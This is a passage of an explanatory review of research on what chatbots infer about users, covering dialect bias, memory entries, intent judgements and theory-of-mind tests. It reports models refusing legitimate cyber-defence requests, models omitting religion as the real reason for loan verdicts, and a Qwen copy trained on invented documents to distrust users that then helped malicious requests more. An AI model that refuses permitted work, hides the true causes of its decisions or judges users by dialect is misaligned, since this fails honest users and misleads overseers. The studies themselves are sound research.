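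Deas and McKeown also applied the probes to the opening messages of 2,000 real conversations, and had the much larger Llama 3.1 405B rate the small models' responses from 1 to 9. Users who seemed warmer or more competent got higher-rated responses. Moving from the lowest possible warmth reading to the highest multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.6 to 2.9, depending on the model, and the same change in competence multiplied them by 1.4 to 2.5. Responses to the most competent-seeming users also contained 50% to 69% fewer hedging and similar words, while warmth had no consistent relationship with hedging.

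These are correlations, and the analysis adjusted only for message and response length. A vague, misspelled question may get a worse and more hesitant answer simply because it is hard to tell what the user wants. Steering the impression while keeping the message the same would separate the two explanations, but Deas and McKeown didn't try this.

### The same message in another dialect

African American Language, also called African American English, is a variety of English that many African Americans speak. In Llama 3.1 8B, the more a tweet resembled this dialect, the lower the probes' readings for competence (a correlation of −0.52) and warmth (−0.32). Those tweets could also have differed in subject or mood, so Deas and McKeown repeated the test with pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in African American Language and one in mainstream English. The African American Language versions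 still got lower readings, especially for competence.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, had already found such prejudice in 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects, and compared the adjectives the models associated with the writers of paired texts. One text begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy".

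In GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". All three were among the five that Americans most associated with African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. The models also matched writers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In invented murder cases, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in the dialect. Texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors produced the pattern too weakly for a general bias against non-standard writing to explain it.

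When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about African Americans by name, the models' strongest associations were all positive. Post-training had apparently changed how the models described the group but not how they judged its dialect. Hofmann and colleagues add that these judgements of the dialect were more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans ever recorded in an experiment. That comparison is uneven because the people in those experiments were asked about a named group. They might also have reacted more harshly to the dialect.

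Newer work suggests that the problem persists. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models judged tweets in the dialect more harshly when comparing them directly with standard English tweets than when scoring each tweet alone. This is worrying for hiring, which involves comparing applicants. Naming the dialect in the prompt increased the bias further, whereas naming the race had made GPT-4's associations more positive. Perhaps post-training has made models careful about race but not about the names of dialects. The paper also reports that fine-tuning can reduce the gap when a model's scores for standard English tweets are used as the target for both dialects.

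*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points to two possible causes. The dialect makes up only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. Reward models, which score answers during post-training, are also about 4% less accurate on texts in the dialect and often give higher scores to mainstream English.

### A user in 128 numbers

Most of what a chatbot might infer about somebody falls outside warmth and competence. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covered 13 attributes. Five are social and demographic: gender, continent, education, income and political orientation. The other eight are the user's intent, emotional state, interaction style, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors, complexity of reasoning, preferred kind of evidence, and whether they want the truth, confirmation or help persuading somebody.

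Their method compresses what a model infers about all 13 into 128 numbers:

1. The model reads a conversation and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. Holmov and colleagues vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the probabilities. They call the result the model's belief.
2. A copy of the model, the "teacher", reads only the conversation. A matrix A turns its activations at one layer, h, into 128 numbers, v = Ah.
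3. Another copy, the "student", gets a question about the user but not the conversation. A matrix B converts the 128 numbers into a change in the student's activations, from h′ to h′ + Bv.
4. Training adjusts A and B until the student's answers match the beliefs from step 1 as closely as possible. The language model itself stays the same.

The student never receives the conversation, so all its information about the user comes from those 128 numbers. Holmov and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Linear probes on the 128 numbers recovered the model's preferred answer 75% to 77% of the time, compared with 79% to 80% for probes on the full activations, which contain 32 times as many numbers.

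Editing the summary to indicate, for example, a woman instead of a man flipped 78% of Llama's answers about the edited attribute, compared with 13% for a random change of the same size. The edits weren't very precise, since they also changed 37% of its answers about other attributes. They flipped fewer answers about the edited attribute in Qwen (51%) and OLMo (44%). In one example, lowering the user's inferred income made the model recommend cheaper travel. Changing the inferred intent affected how often Llama refused harmful requests.

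### Why stated facts are a poor substitute

Much of the earlier research on user models stated facts about the user in the prompt. To test this approach, Holmov and colleagues added sentences such as "I don't have much money" to unrelated tasks and trained probes on the resulting activations. They then tried each kind of probe on both kinds of data. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.34. The ranges cover the three models.

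| What the probe learned from | Tested on stated facts | Tested on natural conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, stated facts | 0.98–0.99 | 0.39–0.43 |
| Activations, natural conversations | 0.58–0.72 | 0.70–0.72 |
| 128 numbers, natural conversations | 0.52–0.70 | 0.66–0.68 |

A probe that is almost perfect on stated facts is therefore close to useless when the user never mentions money. The near-perfect scores were also easy to get, because each attribute value had only four fixed phrasings and the test reused them with new tasks. A probe could succeed by recognising those phrasings without learning anything general about poor users.

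The two tests also use different correct answers. For stated facts, the correct answer is what the sentence says, while for natural conversations it is what the model answered when asked about the user. The second dataset is also only partly natural, since a little over half of it is adversarial prompts from a safety dataset and the rest is real chats. But the probes trained on these conversations transferred reasonably well to stated facts, so the mismatch isn't just a result of using different data.

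None of these scores measures how accurately the models infer people's traits. Nobody asked the users in the real chats what they earned or how they voted. If a model infers that a poor student is rich, a probe that outputs "rich" is scored as correct.

Many of these beliefs seem to be guesses. Llama gave "university" as the education level in 94% of cases. The average of each model's user vectors, which acts as a default user, decoded as a male, middle-income, apolitical European who is emotionally neutral and means no harm. The probes had high confidence only in the absence of harmful intent. The questions also had no "can't tell" option, so a model had to place users on a continent even if they had only asked for help with a spreadsheet. Different wordings of a question produced the model's most common answer 72% to 78% of the time on average, which suggests that some beliefs depend a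 good deal on the wording.

### Users the model recognises

Sometimes a model is told who the user is and doesn't need to guess. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add the user's account e-mail address to the text the model reads. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models 280 different user identities and tested whether this affected the models' work on tasks unrelated to the user.

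In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 chose what to do in a dilemma and then rated its confidence that it would really act that way. Its confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower when the user was a well-known AI figure than when the user was an ordinary person. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, it was 5 points lower. Askell's identity also lowered stated confidence in 22 of 24 models from six families, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Zhong and colleagues chose her because she had one of the largest effects on Claude, so her results overstate the effect of a typical famous user. In a full test of GLM-5.2, a model from another family, her effect ranked 45th.

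The effects were small, but how hard they were to notice matters more. The Claude models' reasoning included an explicit mention of recognising the user in 0.84% of trials, though Sonnet's reasoning was available only as a summary. Someone who wants to know what a chatbot has inferred about them would need to do something other than read its reasoning.

### Showing people their user model

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) proposes using linear probes to give ordinary users a direct view of what a chatbot represents about them. A related paper by many of the same researchers, *What Kind of User Are You?*, found directions in the activations of several open models that correspond to inferences about the user.

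A display like this is only useful if the probes detect what the model infers about the user. Viégas (2024), one of the researchers, gave an example in a talk of how hard this is to tell. When a user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", a probe for socioeconomic status reads "wealthy". The probe might be detecting an inference about the user, or it might be responding to the word "Rolls-Royce". One could check by writing "my neighbour owns a Rolls-Royce" and seeing whether the reading drops.

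Holmov and colleagues count the dashboard study among those that introduced users through artificial cues or personas. Their own probes trained on stated facts failed on other conversations. A dashboard with the same weakness could show that the chatbot has inferred a user is rich when it has made no such inference.

Another approach, described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, uses one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to try to reconstruct the activation from that text. The descriptions can reveal traits of the user, such as gender. They became more informative during training, but the training rewards successful reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions.

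### What ChatGPT writes down

ChatGPT also keeps written notes about its users, called memory entries, between conversations. These are much easier to study than activations, because people can ask for a copy of their data. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers, mostly from Europe and the United States, who had used the European Union's data protection law to obtain them. The histories of 65 volunteers contained memory entries, 2,050 in total.

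ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a request from the user. This figure is probably a little high. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for terms such as "remember" and "store". The terms they list are all English, but 30 of the 65 people mostly used other languages. Even so, requested entries were clearly a small minority.

GPT-4o classified 52% of the entries as containing psychological information. One entry records a user's fear of failure, particularly in career decisions. Most are less intimate. Of the psychological entries, 73% recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences, and 14% recorded an emotion. Still, 35% of participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI says in its documentation that ChatGPT is trained not to store sensitive details unless asked.

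On average, 84% of the words in a memory entry also appear somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. Dash and colleagues describe this as 84% of the memories being directly grounded in what users said, but an entry can reuse somebody's words and still misrepresent them. When GPT-4o judged the meaning instead, it rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased by the user and 14% as logical inferences. It found weak support for 5% and none for 4%, together roughly 185 entries, some of which may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to.

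One of the weakly supported entries came from a user who asked for bands like Nirvana. ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is a sensible guess, since most people who ask this presumably like Nirvana, but the user might have been choosing a present for a friend. The entry leaves out the request, so in later conversations the guess looks the same as something the user said.

Dash and colleagues also built a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might store from a message and suggests a less personal version. For "I really need to quit smoking cannabis", a suitable rewrite is "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the rewrites as revealing less about the user. The answers stayed broadly similar, but users who hide personal details lose advice that depends on them.

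ChatGPT's memory has changed since then. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026), published in June, describes a background process that combines information from many conversations and updates it over time. After a trip, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes a statement that the user went. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, recall of facts rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and accuracy as circumstances change rose from 52.2% to 75.1%. The tests OpenAI describes check whether ChatGPT uses what people have told it, so they don't measure how often it draws a wrong conclusion about somebody's character or motives.

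The percentages from Dash and colleagues describe the older list of saved memories, which some users can still use. Each entry on that list had a message that triggered it, so researchers could compare the two. A summary drawn from many conversations will be harder to check this way.

Users can now read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, and sometimes see which sources contributed to a response. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that neither the summary nor the list of sources is complete. Choosing "Don't mention this again" doesn't delete the original source. The summary covers only remembered information, so if a chatbot takes Dana's manager for less competent because of his dialect, correcting the summary won't help him, because his next message will be in the same dialect.

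## Judging whether a user means harm

Suppose Dana's manager asks a chatbot how to open a locked phone. He may have forgotten his own passcode, or the phone may be Dana's. The question is the same either way, and if he adds that the phone is his, the chatbot can't check. The work on belief self-distillation showed that what a model infers about a user's intent affects whether it refuses.

The chatbot can judge the request or the person. Judging the request means asking what the answer could do in the wrong hands and how much it would help in the right ones. Judging the person means estimating how likely this user is to misuse the answer. A simple rule combines the two judgements. Helping does more good than harm on average if

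p < B / (B + H)

where p is the probability that the user means harm, B is the good done by helping a well-meaning user, and H is the harm done by helping a malicious one.

If helping a snoop get into a locked phone is 20 times as bad as helping a locked-out owner is good, the chatbot should help as long as the probability that the user is a snoop is below 1/21, or about 5%. The chatbot should refuse to give instructions that could kill thousands of people even if nearly everyone who asks is a student or a novelist, and a cake recipe can do so little harm that the user's character hardly matters. An estimate of the user changes the decision only in cases between these extremes.

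A chatbot can also choose an answer that doesn't require judging the user's intent. Phone makers generally let people erase a locked phone and set it up again with the owner's account password. Explaining that procedure helps an owner and is little use to anyone else, so the chatbot doesn't have to decide whether the manager owns the phone.

### One task, three intentions

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adjust their help when the user's intent changes but the task stays the same. The researchers built 115 sets of requests. A set about phones might include a benign request from an owner who forgot the passcode, a malicious one from somebody who wants to read an ex-partner's messages, and an ambiguous one that gives no reason. Each set also has four rewordings of the ambiguous request, for 805 requests in total. GPT-5.4 wrote the requests and Claude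 Sonnet 4.6 filtered them. Four students checked the sets and accepted the intended labels for intent in 98% to 100% of their judgements.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also rated how helpful and how harmful the responses of 20 models were. Uppaal and colleagues converted each helpfulness rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and each harmfulness rating to either 1 (safe) or 0 (unsafe). They multiplied the two numbers, so an unsafe response scores 0 however helpful it is.

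A model that gave full and safe help with benign and ambiguous requests, and flatly refused malicious ones, would average about 0.67. GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.56, and the average across models was 0.42. On ambiguous requests alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and the average model 0.48. Models lost points there mostly by giving unsafe answers, because models that stayed safe were almost as helpful with ambiguous requests as with benign ones.

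Models rarely refused the ambiguous requests. The table shows what they did instead, averaged over all the models.

| Response to an ambiguous request | Share of responses | Share of these that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| General discussion of the topic | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer | 22% | 52% |

Explaining the phone maker's reset procedure would help the user with a safer version of the task. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that keeping an answer general doesn't reliably make it safe. That seems right, although models may give general answers to the riskiest requests, which would make such answers look less safe than they are.

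The wording of an ambiguous request also affected whether models answered it safely. Across five wordings of the same request, models gave only safe answers in 53% of cases, only unsafe answers in 21%, and a mix in 25%. Most of the models ran on settings that normally add some randomness to their answers, so a few of the mixed results would probably have appeared even without rewording.

A model can give an unsafe answer without having misread the situation. Uppaal and colleagues asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate for the ambiguous requests it had answered unsafely. Some models often answered that no limits were needed. GPT-5.4 more often answered that it should limit its help or refuse, although it had done neither.

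The benchmark also scores consistency, the share of tasks for which a model is safe on all three versions. This is an imperfect measure of whether a model responds to intent. Suppose a model gives 6 unsafe answers to 30 requests about ten tasks. If they fall in six different tasks, it scores 40%. If they cover all three versions of two tasks, it scores 80%, even though it was unsafe in those two tasks whatever the user intended. A model that refused every request would score 100%.

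The automatic grader is also least reliable on ambiguous requests, which matter most here. In a check on 120 requests, its harm scores for the ambiguous ones differed from human scores by an average of 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, and it seems to have been too lenient. Nobody actually sent the ambiguous requests, so they have no hidden intent, and the benchmark can't measure how well models guess intentions that users leave unstated. It measures how models respond to intentions that users express.

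### Defenders who sound like attackers

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, so with hindsight every refusal by a model was a mistake.

Overall, three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. These figures count evasive answers, such as advice to consult a professional, as refusals. A program identified the evasive answers by their typical phrases.

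The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained security-sensitive words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests without them. Defenders need these words as much as attackers do, so the models were to some extent inferring intent from vocabulary.

However, sensitive words explain few of the refusals. The percentages imply that only about 5% of the requests, or roughly 120, contained one, and that these account for fewer than 40 of the 291 refusals. Campbell and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models had refused. A classifier given only whether a request contained sensitive words or a claim of permission ranked a refused request above an accepted one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used embeddings, numerical summaries of a text's meaning, did so 83% of the time. The models were apparently reacting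 to how closely a request's meaning resembled that of harmful requests, and sensitive words are only part of that resemblance.

Refusal rates also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to break into and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading system logs. Campbell and colleagues describe the requests with and without sensitive words as equivalent in meaning, but they sorted the requests by keyword and don't seem to have matched them by task. Some of the gap between 30.5% and 11.2% may therefore come from differences in what the students asked for.

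Saying they had permission didn't help the students. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or a defensive role, and 11.6% of the rest. Students may have mentioned these details mainly when a task was sensitive. The models may also have learned that people who mean harm often claim to be authorised, which would make the claim weak evidence that a user is honest.

Some of the refusals may have been reasonable, because the models saw only the text and an attacker could have sent the same text. The study measures how much refusals hinder honest users, but it includes no malicious requests, so it can't show how much harm the same caution would prevent.

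### Models that expect the worst of their users

To estimate p, a model needs a prior for how many users mean harm, and it may get one from what it has read about users. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested this in *Social Priors* by training copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on four sets of about 12,400 invented documents, such as news articles, policy briefs and forum threads. All four describe the same everyday uses of AI but give users different motives. For example, researchers ask for literature reviews to make findings useful to the public in one set, and to mislead funders and hurt rival groups in another. Users in the other two sets pursue legitimate goals of their own or just want to finish the task.

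I'll call the copy that read about exploitative users distrustful and the one that read about helpful users trusting. In a trust game, each copy had $10 and could send some of it to another player, who received triple the amount and could return part of it. When the record showed that this player had returned little in ten earlier games, the distrustful copy sent $0.08 on average and the trusting copy $4.30. The distrustful copy sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return, so it distrusted people rather than disliking risk in general.

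These amounts are an odd measure of trust, though, because the original model sent more to a stranger who had exploited ten other players ($3.93) than to one with no record ($1.54). The distrustful copy also sent more than the original did to a stranger with no record ($3.47).

The models' judgements of intent are easier to interpret. Kumar and colleagues used 300 sets from *OpenSafeIntent*, apparently from a larger version with 700, and asked the models whether each user's intent was positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the average probability of "negative".

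| Request | Distrustful copy | Original model and other three copies |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 78% | 2% or less |
| Ambiguous | 99% | 23% or less |
| Malicious | 87% to 100% | 87% to 100% |

The distrustful copy also inferred scheming from ordinary requests for advice. One user asked whether it would be wrong not to help their husband negotiate over a car repair. The original model inferred that the user felt unappreciated and wanted balance in the relationship. The distrustful copy described the user as trying to use the task for "emotional leverage".

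Despite this suspicion, the copy helped more with malicious requests than the original model did. On a scale from 0 for refusing to 1 for helping directly, it scored 0.27 and the original scored 0.03. It was only slightly less helpful with benign requests (0.79 against 0.87). It evidently helped many people whose intent it had just judged negative. The training probably changed more than its view of users, since the copy also scored far higher on tests of psychopathy and other dark traits. It may have learned to take part in exploitation from the many accounts of it in its training.

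No developer would train a model mainly on such stories, but small amounts also had an effect. When the exploitative-user documents made up 1% of the training text, the model endorsed their claims about users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on web text alone. The leading models that Kumar and colleagues surveyed showed no sign of sharing the distrustful copy's view, since they attributed the largest share of AI use to legitimate self-interest.

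### A bad history and a neutral request

Kumar and colleagues also tested the models with users who had made five earlier requests. They wrote two versions of each request. For instance, an instructor asks for a lesson outline that suits students with different levels of preparation, or for one that leaves out inconvenient context and gives the class an edge over others.

Given only a user's exploitative history, the original model estimated the probability of negative intent at 0.78. Two control models, which had read stories of good and bad luck that was nobody's fault, estimated it at 0.74 and 0.77. When the same user then made a neutral request, the control models' estimates were only 0.01 to 0.02.

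This could be fairness. People who cheat at work also make ordinary requests, such as asking for a packing list, and a chatbot that treated every such request as part of a scheme would nearly always be wrong. Suppose a model assigns a 78% probability to a user being exploitative, and estimates that exploitative users mean harm by one neutral request in 50. The probability that this request is harmful is then 0.78 × 0.02, or about 0.016. The observed figure could therefore come from a model that took full account of the history or from one that ignored it.

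Ambiguous requests are a better test, because a user's history should matter more when the request is unclear. Replacing a kind history with an exploitative one raised the original model's estimated probability of negative intent by 0.09 and the control models' by at most 0.12. So the history affected the models' estimates, but only slightly. If the models had treated exploitative users as meaning harm by even half of their ambiguous requests, the rise should have been nearly 0.4.

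Giving the history little weight may still be sensible, because someone who behaves badly in one way won't necessarily do so in another. An instructor who wants an edge over other classes isn't much more likely than anyone else to break into a computer. But if Dana's manager had earlier told the chatbot that he wanted to know whom she was texting, his question about the phone would look much more suspicious. Ignoring that remark would mean missing relevant evidence, even if it looked fair. An experiment that varied how closely the history relates to the new request could show much better than these figures whether the low weight reflects fairness or forgetting.

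The type of history made no difference to how the distrustful copy judged ambiguous requests. An exploitative history could hardly have raised a 99% probability of malice, but a kind one should have lowered it. If five kind requests were independent and each was twice as likely to come from a well-meaning user as from a malicious one, the probability should have fallen from 99% to 76%.

### Assuming good intentions

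OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. It says that if a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should typically assume the best and comply. The model should also never ask about the user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

OpenAI says its models should refuse to help a user who indicates an illicit purpose, even if the models would give someone else the same information, because helping would implicitly endorse the plan. In one example, a user who says they are building a bomb asks for the volume of a sphere. The model should refuse even though the formula is in school textbooks, so the decision here depends on the user's stated purpose and not on how dangerous the information is.

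OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which presented the first version, already included assuming best intentions among the default behaviours. The changes listed for December 2025 and August 2026 in *Model Release Notes* (2026) don't mention the rule. But the rule is a goal, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Spec prohibits.

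The main argument for good faith is that most users mean no harm and a model has little evidence for identifying those who do. Models that judged whether people were lying did barely better than chance, and there is no obvious reason why they would be much better at detecting plans that users don't mention. Unfounded suspicion also harms innocent users, such as the students in the competition. It may fall more heavily on speakers of some dialects if a model associates those dialects with bad character. Asking users for their reasons wouldn't help much, because someone snooping through another person's phone can also claim to own it.

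The main argument against giving users the benefit of the doubt is scale. If a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users and one in 10,000 is malicious, that is tens of thousands of people, and few of them will announce their plans. Kumar and colleagues also warn that a uniformly favourable view of users may not be well calibrated, since the trusting copy of their model kept sending money to players with a long record of exploiting others.

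OpenAI partly answers this objection by treating the most dangerous information separately in its rules. The assumption of good faith then applies mainly where H is moderate, so the harm from a small share of malicious users doesn't outweigh the benefit to everyone else. OpenAI also leaves spam and scams mostly to safeguards outside the model, because the harm depends on how people later use the text.

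OpenAI does expect its models to infer unstated intentions in one situation. If the context strongly suggests that a user's life is at risk, the model should respond supportively. OpenAI therefore wants its models to be quicker to infer that users may harm themselves than that they may harm others. That makes sense, because offering unneeded support usually does less harm than refusing an honest request.

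A company can also check who somebody is before the conversation starts. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes two levels of access, available since August, for approved cyber defenders doing security work they are explicitly authorised to do. Such checks give the company evidence about a user that the text of a request can't provide, and they might have suited the students in the competition. But they are practical only for professional or organised work, since hardly anyone would apply for approval just to get back into their own phone.

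## Why a model's judgement of a person is hard to predict in advance

Suppose a manager pastes an account of Dana's missed deadline into a chatbot and asks whether Dana is careless. An outsider may not be able to predict the answer, and neither may the chatbot, since a model may not have accurate information about its own tendencies. A prediction that works for one model and one way of asking may also fail for others, so a study of last year's model may not show what this year's will do.

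Even a perfectly consistent model's judgements would be hard for outsiders to predict. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't settle what a person wants, so a model has to add assumptions, which its users can't see. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* gives an example from the GPT-4 and LLaMA2 models. One of its tests used faux pas, remarks that offend somebody because the speaker doesn't know something. LLaMA2 did better than people and GPT-4 struggled, but the scores didn't show why. When the researchers varied how likely the speaker was to know, they found that LLaMA2's success was illusory. It may simply have leaned towards assuming ignorance, which is the right assumption for a faux pas. GPT-4 could make the inference but was reluctant to commit to a conclusion.

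### Sam and the bag of popcorn

Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how well passing one false-belief test predicts whether a model will pass the next. Michal Kosinski first reported that GPT-3.5 did about as well as nine-year-olds. In the published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), a model passed a task only if it got all eight variants of a story right, including some in which the character's belief was true. Under that rule, GPT-3.5 passed 20% of the 40 tasks and GPT-4 passed 75%, a score similar to that of six-year-olds.

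In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) replied to the first version by slightly changing its stories. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 sensibly gave a 99% probability that she believes it contains chocolate. The probability was still 95% when Ullman made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, and 98% when Sam couldn't read. In one variant, an accidental double space changed GPT-3.5's answer about which food Sam was delighted to have found.

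Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. A machine that knows 5 × 5 but fails completely on 213 × 261 hasn't learned to multiply, however many easy problems it gets right. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, points out that language models have never seen a transparent bag, so the alteration may be less trivial for them than for us. This disagreement matters little for prediction, because anyone who had seen GPT-3.5 pass the original test would have expected it to pass the altered one.

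Newer models pass most of these altered tests. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) used new stories based on seven of them, in case models had seen Ullman's in training. Claude got full marks on five of the seven when it reasoned before answering, and averaged 70% on the same five when it didn't. Without reasoning, it once concluded that a boy who had filled a shoebox with toys and labelled it "nike shoes" himself would believe the box held shoes. It changed its answer when asked "Why?".

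Nearly every model failed the other two alterations, including GPT-5, which got only half marks on one of them. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase while Adu is out. Adu should see it when he comes back, but Claude identified the story as a classic false-belief task and predicted that he would look on the chest. However, the intended answer assumes that Adu notices the flower before he starts searching.

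The same model can score differently on different tests, even when the tests are unaltered. In a study from *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5 was nearly perfect where GPT-4o was erratic. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) reports differences and variances that imply scores of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Those tasks were evidently harder, since people did badly too, but the general claim that GPT-5 passes false-belief tests would still be a poor basis for predicting its score on the next one.

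### What the word "thinks" does

In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) found that a single word, "thinks", changes the answer. They gave 17 open models 192 variants of the classic story about a moved object. In half of the variants, the main character sees the move. The model then completes either "she thinks the book is in the…" or "she goes to get the book from the…". The table shows how often one of the models, OLMo 2 13B, answered correctly before post-training.

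| Main character | "goes to get" | "thinks" |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the move (true belief) | 90% | 19% |
| Missed the move (false belief) | 54% | 94% |

People tend to say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when they are unsure whether that is true or know it is false, and "Alex knows" when it is true. The model has apparently learned this and takes "thinks" as a hint that the character is wrong. Kouwenhoven and colleagues cite work showing that the wording affects people similarly. If the effect extends beyond these stories, a model that reads a manager's comment "Dana thinks the deadline was Friday" may take it as a hint that the deadline wasn't Friday.

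Training models to follow instructions weakened the effect, while training them to reason strengthened it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues read the answers from next-word probabilities, so their reasoning models had no chance to reason before answering. This may explain why their result seems to contradict de Haan and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps. Someone who knew only that a developer had added reasoning training couldn't have predicted whether the new version would do better or worse.

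### One quarrel, told several ways

A manager's question about Dana may have no right answer, unlike a false-belief story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested such cases with 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault. Another model then rewrote each dispute without changing the conflict. The researchers also varied the instructions for 100 of the original texts.

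| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| One added line of self-criticism, self-defence or other people's opinions | 10.8% |
| The narrative perspective | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider the first figure mostly noise, because the models' verdicts varied across three runs on the same unchanged text in 8.3% of cases. But three runs are more likely to disagree with each other than one new run is to differ from their majority, so noise alone would probably change only 3% to 6% of verdicts. Trivial edits may therefore have a small effect of their own.

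Perspective has a much larger effect. The rewritten versions also dropped the forum's vocabulary, so perspective may not explain all of the difference. Still, the result fits the finding that models form different impressions of "me" and of the author of a quoted text.

Adding a line in someone's defence can also make models judge them more harshly. One man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced his closing question, those three blamed him instead. His behaviour towards her was the same in both versions, though a reader might reasonably think less of someone so sure of himself.

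The 55% figure is less certain because, without instructions, the models gave free-form advice that another model had to sort into verdicts, and human checkers agreed on the exact category only 66% of the time. But part of the change is clearly real. The share of answers blaming only the narrator dropped from 38% to 9%, as the models mostly offered support and practical advice. A benchmark that forces a verdict would exaggerate how often these models blame people in ordinary conversation.

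The four models are now old. Four reasoning models of similar age, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, changed 19.4% of their verdicts and weren't clearly more consistent.

### From one model or task to another

Models also differ in how sensitive they are to wording. Moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but 11% of Claude's. With 100 texts each, these figures are imprecise, but the gap is too large to be chance. GPT-4.1 was also the most consistent of the four models when it judged the same text again with nothing changed, so anyone relying on that result would have underestimated how much moving the instructions affected its verdicts.

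Results may not carry over between tasks even within one model. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o3 try to persuade a simple program to choose one of three policies by revealing facts about them. o3 excelled when it could see what the program knew and wanted. When it had to find this out by asking, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well in both conditions. A chatbot given three lines about someone would also have to ask what that person knows and wants, whereas most theory-of-mind tests provide this information. Yet o3 persuaded human targets better than human persuaders did, so persuading someone is weak evidence of understanding them.

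Models can also misread natural speech. In *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2025) asked three models to track the beliefs and goals of people searching a building together. The models made systematic errors when the dialogue required spatial reasoning or contained hesitations and false starts.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

A model's explanation of one verdict may not help predict the next, because it may omit something that affected the verdict. If a model calls Dana careless for ignoring two reminders, we would expect a kinder verdict on a colleague who got none, but an unstated factor could make that prediction wrong. Wu and Shi's probes suggested that a model can report more virtue than it represents, and other researchers have found omissions by changing one fact about a person at a time.

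In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models decide on job, loan and university applications. In one test, they added a sentence about the applicant's religion to 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision changed, only 12.4% of its responses gave religion as a reason. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying for one version of the applicant but as outweighed by good credit for the other.

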